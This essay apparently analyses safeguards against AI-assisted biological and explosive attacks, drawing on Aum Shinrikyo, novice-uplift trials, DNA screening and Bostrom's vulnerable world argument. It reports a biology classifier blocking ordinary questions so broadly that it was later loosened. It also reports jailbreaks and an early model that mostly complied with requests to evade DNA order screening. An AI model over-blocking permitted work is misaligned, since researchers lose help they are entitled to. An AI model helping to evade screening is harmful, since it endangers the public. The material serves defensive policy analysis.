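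The objection is roughly right about a committed attacker who can switch to an equally capable chatbot in a minute, but not about people who stop after one or two refusals or attacks for which the next-best source is much worse. The number of attackers also isn't fixed. Dugan and colleagues found that hijackings became more frequent after several successes close together, probably because other people saw that hijacking worked. A chatbot known to help with attacks could likewise attract people who would never have searched for one, as well as those other companies had refused.

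Ordinary crime gives some reason to think that many people don't search far for an alternative, but changing chatbots is much easier than finding a new neighbourhood to burgle. No company can see what its refused users do on a competitor's service, so nobody knows whether the casual or the determined pattern is more common among people planning violence. Public rankings may also shorten the search. FAR.AI withheld the details of its successful jailbreaks and warned the companies before publishing, but anyone who reads the leaderboard learns which chatbot to try first.

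## Which safeguards hold whatever the attacker will pay?

An attacker who is willing to try every chatbot, work on the attack every evening and die in it can still fail for lack of skill or materials. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and kept trying for years, yet its biological weapons apparently never hurt anyone. Denial aims to keep attackers from getting the skill or materials they lack, so it doesn't depend on what they are willing to sacrifice.

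### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a yoga studio in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that the cult should hasten the apocalypse. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages, describes the findings.

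The cult made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. In 1990, it sprayed large amounts from trucks near US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, and nobody seems to have fallen ill. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. In 1993, the cult sprayed a slurry of anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody seems to have fallen ill.

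Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful strain of either organism. Even with one, it would have struggled to grow, handle and spread it. The head of the programme had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked practical experience with bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum did make the nerve agent sarin, and used it to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its failure with biology therefore didn't prevent mass murder, though a successful anthrax attack could have killed far more.

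Aum was also more sensitive to risk than its goal of bringing about the end of the world suggests. It avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections, a reliable source, apparently because it feared that investigators could trace the order after an attack. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the group dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

Aum is a single, unusual case. Bleek warns that the group's bungling contributed about as much to its failure as the difficulty of the task did, so a more careful group might succeed.

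### How much current models help

An AI model could supply some of the expertise that Aum lacked. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that scientists use in gene therapy. Half the novices had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models without safety classifiers. Few novices in either group completed the core tasks, with four of the 77 who had models succeeding (5.2%) and five of the 76 who did not (6.6%).

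The models did seem to help with parts of the work. The group with models had a higher success rate than the group without them at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that clumsiness at the bench explained fewer of the failures in a DNA assembly task than the original analysis had suggested. That analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. But the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, which makes the success rate at the bench as high as 41%. Bad advice from the models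 contributed to the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model.

Current models know more than most experts can recall. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored about 61% on a difficult virology test with its biological classifiers switched off, compared with 21.6% for human experts. Doing well on a test is still some way from building a working weapon, and Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines that gap. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

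Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thinks, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that the second judgement rests mostly on tests in which people worked with the model and found its advice lacking. Anthropic thought that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Aum was such an attacker. It had money, buildings and some scientific training, but apparently nobody who could tell it what it was doing wrong.

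The number of steps in an attack affects how much this help matters, and moderate help with every step can be more dangerous than excellent help with one. Suppose a weapon takes five steps and an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A model that raises the chance at one step to 90% triples the total to 0.73%. A model that raises the chance at every step to 60% increases the total 32-fold, to 7.8%.

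The same calculation shows why controls on materials are still useful when models are good. If a control cuts the chance of completing one step from 30% to 3%, the chance of completing all five falls by 90%, however much the model helps with the other four. In practice the steps aren't independent, since a person who is good at one is probably good at the next, and a persistent attacker can retry. But forecasters seem to agree that laboratory skill is only part of the problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success with only a doubling in the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

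Practical inexperience is probably the weakest of these barriers against someone with unlimited patience. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to biological harm need only the basic skills. The five people who completed the trial's core tasks using only the internet lend some support to this argument, although they had a legal laboratory and the right materials. Because a patient attacker can keep practising, a safeguard designer should not rely on inexperience as a barrier.

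### Five ways to deny the means

The measures below remove different things, and each also imposes costs on people who mean no harm.

| Measure | What it removes | Main weak point | Who else bears the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering training data | The model's own knowledge of a dangerous subject | The user may find the information and give it to the model | Researchers who need that knowledge |
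| Field-wide classifiers | Answers on a whole subject, such as virology | Jailbreaks and requests that the classifier misses | Students and scientists in the field |
| Vetted access | The least restricted version of a model | A dangerous person in an approved organisation | Small or little-known laboratories |
| Screening DNA orders | Made-to-order DNA | Suppliers that don't screen, or screen badly | Customers whose orders wait for a check |
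| Controls on explosive precursors | Chemicals for making bombs | Buyers with a plausible reason, and products still on general sale | Farmers, hobbyists and small firms |

None of these safeguards does much against governments, which have their own scientists and suppliers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that similarly concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to rely on deterrence against a state programme.

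### Keeping knowledge out of the model

In data filtering, a developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on data without material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtering caused no noticeable loss of ability in other subjects.

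Filtering the training data is especially useful for open-weight models, because users can remove a model's refusals but can't extract knowledge it never had. It also applies regardless of motive, since the model lacks the same facts whether the user is a curious student or a would-be martyr.

However, the filtered models could use dangerous information supplied during a conversation, for example through a search tool. To exploit this, an attacker would have to find and recognise the right documents, which is hard for a novice but not for an expert. The experiment also used small models. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, so the result may not apply to the most capable systems.

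### Blocking a whole field

A field-wide classifier blocks a subject for every user, whatever their reason for asking, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding their intentions. This avoids the main difficulty of monitoring, which is that a novelist and a murderer can write the same thing.

The drawback is that the model won't help legitimate users either. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed many biology questions to a weaker model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

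Developers may also have to decide what to block before they know how dangerous a capability is. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

The SecureBio tests show how much can depend on a single layer. One benchmark consists of requests for help evading DNA order screening. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biological classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. With the full safeguards on, every version refused all the requests.

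The early weakness mattered because an attacker might get past the classifiers, or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted user. A second layer helps only if it catches requests that the first misses. If each layer independently misses 1% of dangerous requests, one in 10,000 gets past both, but if they miss the same requests, 1% still get through. A perfect score on one benchmark doesn't show that the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker.

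### Saving the strongest version for vetted users

Vetted access reduces the harm from blocks on whole fields by letting approved scientists and security staff past them. An early version of Mythos went to about 150 organisations from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In November, Anthropic invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version through two verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI can also turn off its biological classifiers for trusted users.

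This is a much higher barrier than a refusal for a lone attacker with no employer or qualifications. They can't get past it by rephrasing a question, and may be unable to fake a research institution however long they try. They could still steal an approved user's account, so the developer also has to protect access after granting it. A talented student or a small laboratory in a poor country may face almost the same barrier as the attacker.

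Vetting is weakest against people who already belong to respectable institutions. Bleek, writing in 2011, knew of only two attempts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. One was by Aum, a cult with thousands of members, and it failed. The other was the anthrax letters posted to American journalists and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the successful attack was carried out by one insider.

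AI companies have already faced a version of this problem. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Vetted users therefore still need monitoring. Monitoring them should be easier than monitoring the public, because there are far fewer of them and the developer knows who they are and what they are supposed to be working on.

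### DNA orders and explosive chemicals

Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. To screen an order, the company compares it with known dangerous sequences and ideally checks who the customer is. Screening works even if the attacker got perfect instructions from an unprotected model, and it leaves the kind of trail that scared Aum away from legitimate suppliers.

But not all suppliers screen well. In a 2023 test by MIT researchers, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped orders that good screening should have stopped. AI tools can also redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software doesn't detect them. Wittmann and colleagues reported this problem in *Science* in 2025 and helped to update the software, which then detected about 97% of the designs most likely to work. An attacker who can keep ordering may eventually obtain one of the 3% that the software misses, unless the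 supplier investigates the first suspicious order.

A poorly protected general-purpose model could weaken DNA screening, a safeguard that another industry runs. On SecureBio's screening benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% with all its biological safeguards removed. The public version refused the task. This was a computer test, so it doesn't show that anyone could turn the resulting DNA into a weapon. DNA screening also doesn't cover every route, because some dangerous organisms occur in nature.

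Controls on explosive precursors apply the same idea to ordinary chemicals. Since 2021, EU rules have restricted sales to the public of certain chemicals above set concentrations and required sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Anders Breivik registered a farm business to buy fertiliser for the bomb he set off in Oslo in 2011, and a buyer like him could still look legitimate today because farms need fertiliser. The Palm Springs clinic bomber allegedly got a chemical from a second man, and the Las Vegas bomber used fireworks.

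It is hard to measure how many bombings are prevented by controls on bomb ingredients, since bombings are rare and police tactics change at the same time. Even when the controls don't prevent an attack, they may force the bomber to use weaker ingredients or to deal with a suspicious shopkeeper. They cannot remove from sale every ingredient that is also used on farms or in kitchens.

### Bostrom's argument

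Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), explains why deterring nearly everyone may not be enough. He asks what would have happened if people could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never want to use one, but human motives vary so much that a few would, out of ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks more than one person in a million plausibly belongs to this group and can't be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city, civilisation would not survive, even if the police were certain to catch them all afterwards.

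His broader hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at preventive policing and global governance. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The danger depends on how many people have the means as well as on how many have the motive. If r is the share of people willing to attack at any cost, and M people are able to do it, the chance that at least one person is both willing and able is

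1 − (1 − r)^M

This table uses one in a million for r and assumes that ability and willingness are unrelated.

| People able to carry out the attack | Expected number who are also willing | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

Deterrence can't lower these figures, because r already includes only people whom punishment won't stop. Denial can, because it lowers M. For example, if 150 approved organisations each gave 100 people access to a dangerous capability, the chance that at least one of the 15,000 belonged to the residual would be about 1.5%. If a billion members of the public had the same access, we would expect about 1,000 of them to belong to it.

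Bostrom thinks that denying attackers materials or knowledge can fail. Restricting materials fails if the ingredients are already everywhere, as in his example of glass, metal and batteries. Secrecy only delays the spread of a dangerous idea, because other scientists can rediscover it. For a weapon that is both devastating and easy to make, he thinks a state would need to watch its citizens closely enough to stop them while they are preparing an attack.

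### Is it really one in a million?

Bostrom offers one in a million as a plausible figure rather than a measured one. If the true share is one in 100 million, the figure in the middle row of the table falls from 63% to 1%. Righetti's estimate for people with an ordinary science degree, 0.03 attempts per million people a year, provides a rough check. At that rate, a million such people would make one attempt about every 33 years. That is not far from Bostrom's figure over a working life, but Righetti's estimate also relies heavily on judgement.

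If models make success look likelier, attempts at biological terrorism will be more common than the historical record suggests. That record seems reassuring because known attempts are very rare, even though American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022 alone, as Jia and colleagues point out. But many people who would like to cause an epidemic may never try, because they know they would fail.

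In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that people move in and out of the residual, and he thinks totalitarian governments and ideologies push many of them in. More surveillance could therefore create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. Instead, he proposes deradicalisation and mapping which future technologies are dangerous before anyone develops them.

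His main illustration is a character in a science-fiction novel, which doesn't show how often this happens. Attacks rose after internment in Northern Ireland, which is better evidence that repression can backfire, but that case involved an organised movement with far more limited aims than destroying civilisation.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of attackers in the residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one attacker or thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, the risk from n attackers is proportional to log n, so halving n cuts the risk by a fraction log 2 / log n, or about 8% for 8,000 attackers.

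By the same reasoning, surveillance that doubled the residual would raise the risk by only about 8%, so Ćirković's objection is weaker if Bostrom's assumptions are right. The objection is much stronger for attacks that each kill a limited number of people, because twice as many attackers would cause about twice the harm.

### Does the argument justify mass surveillance?

Bostrom illustrates extreme surveillance with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone would wear around the neck and that would send video and sound to computers for analysis. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global economic output. An early reader worried in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* that people would report this hypothetical as a policy recommendation.

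Bostrom acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the potential downsides, which are serious. A government with such a system could use it against opponents, and a dictator who controlled it might be impossible to remove. False alarms would also affect a huge number of people.

Bostrom's argument supports surveillance on this scale only for weapons that are devastating, easy to make and impossible to control through their ingredients. Biological weapons don't yet meet the second and third conditions, as Aum's failure and the trial of novices suggest. Bostrom also mentions more targeted measures for biology, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA so that people can't buy their own machines. His argument is therefore a good reason to protect these bottlenecks while they exist, but it gives little reason to read everyone's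 chats today.

### Knives, guns and threats

Denial works best when an attack requires something scarce that few other people need. A developer can check thousands of virologists individually, and a DNA supplier can examine an unusual order, but nobody can vet everyone who buys a common item like a kitchen knife.

A safeguard can also reasonably cause more inconvenience when the possible harm is greater. If a lone attacker's epidemic killed a million people, Righetti's estimate of a 1% yearly risk with strong AI help would mean an expected 10,000 deaths a year. A classifier that halved the risk would save an average of 5,000 lives a year, which could justify considerable inconvenience for virologists. Blocking every question about knives would prevent very few deaths and inconvenience far more people.

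Guns are a little different, because a government can restrict who buys them, though an AI company can't. About a third of the attackers in the FBI's study already owned a gun. A violent threat requires even less, since anyone who can type a request for a threatening letter can type the letter. Refusing the request may still be right, but it doesn't make the threat impossible.

Some attacks could move from the first group to the second. If future models and cheap equipment let an ordinary person make a biological weapon from things at home, vetting and screening would do as little to prevent it as they now do to prevent knife attacks. Developers therefore can't rely on a test from 2025 to show that novices still lack the means.
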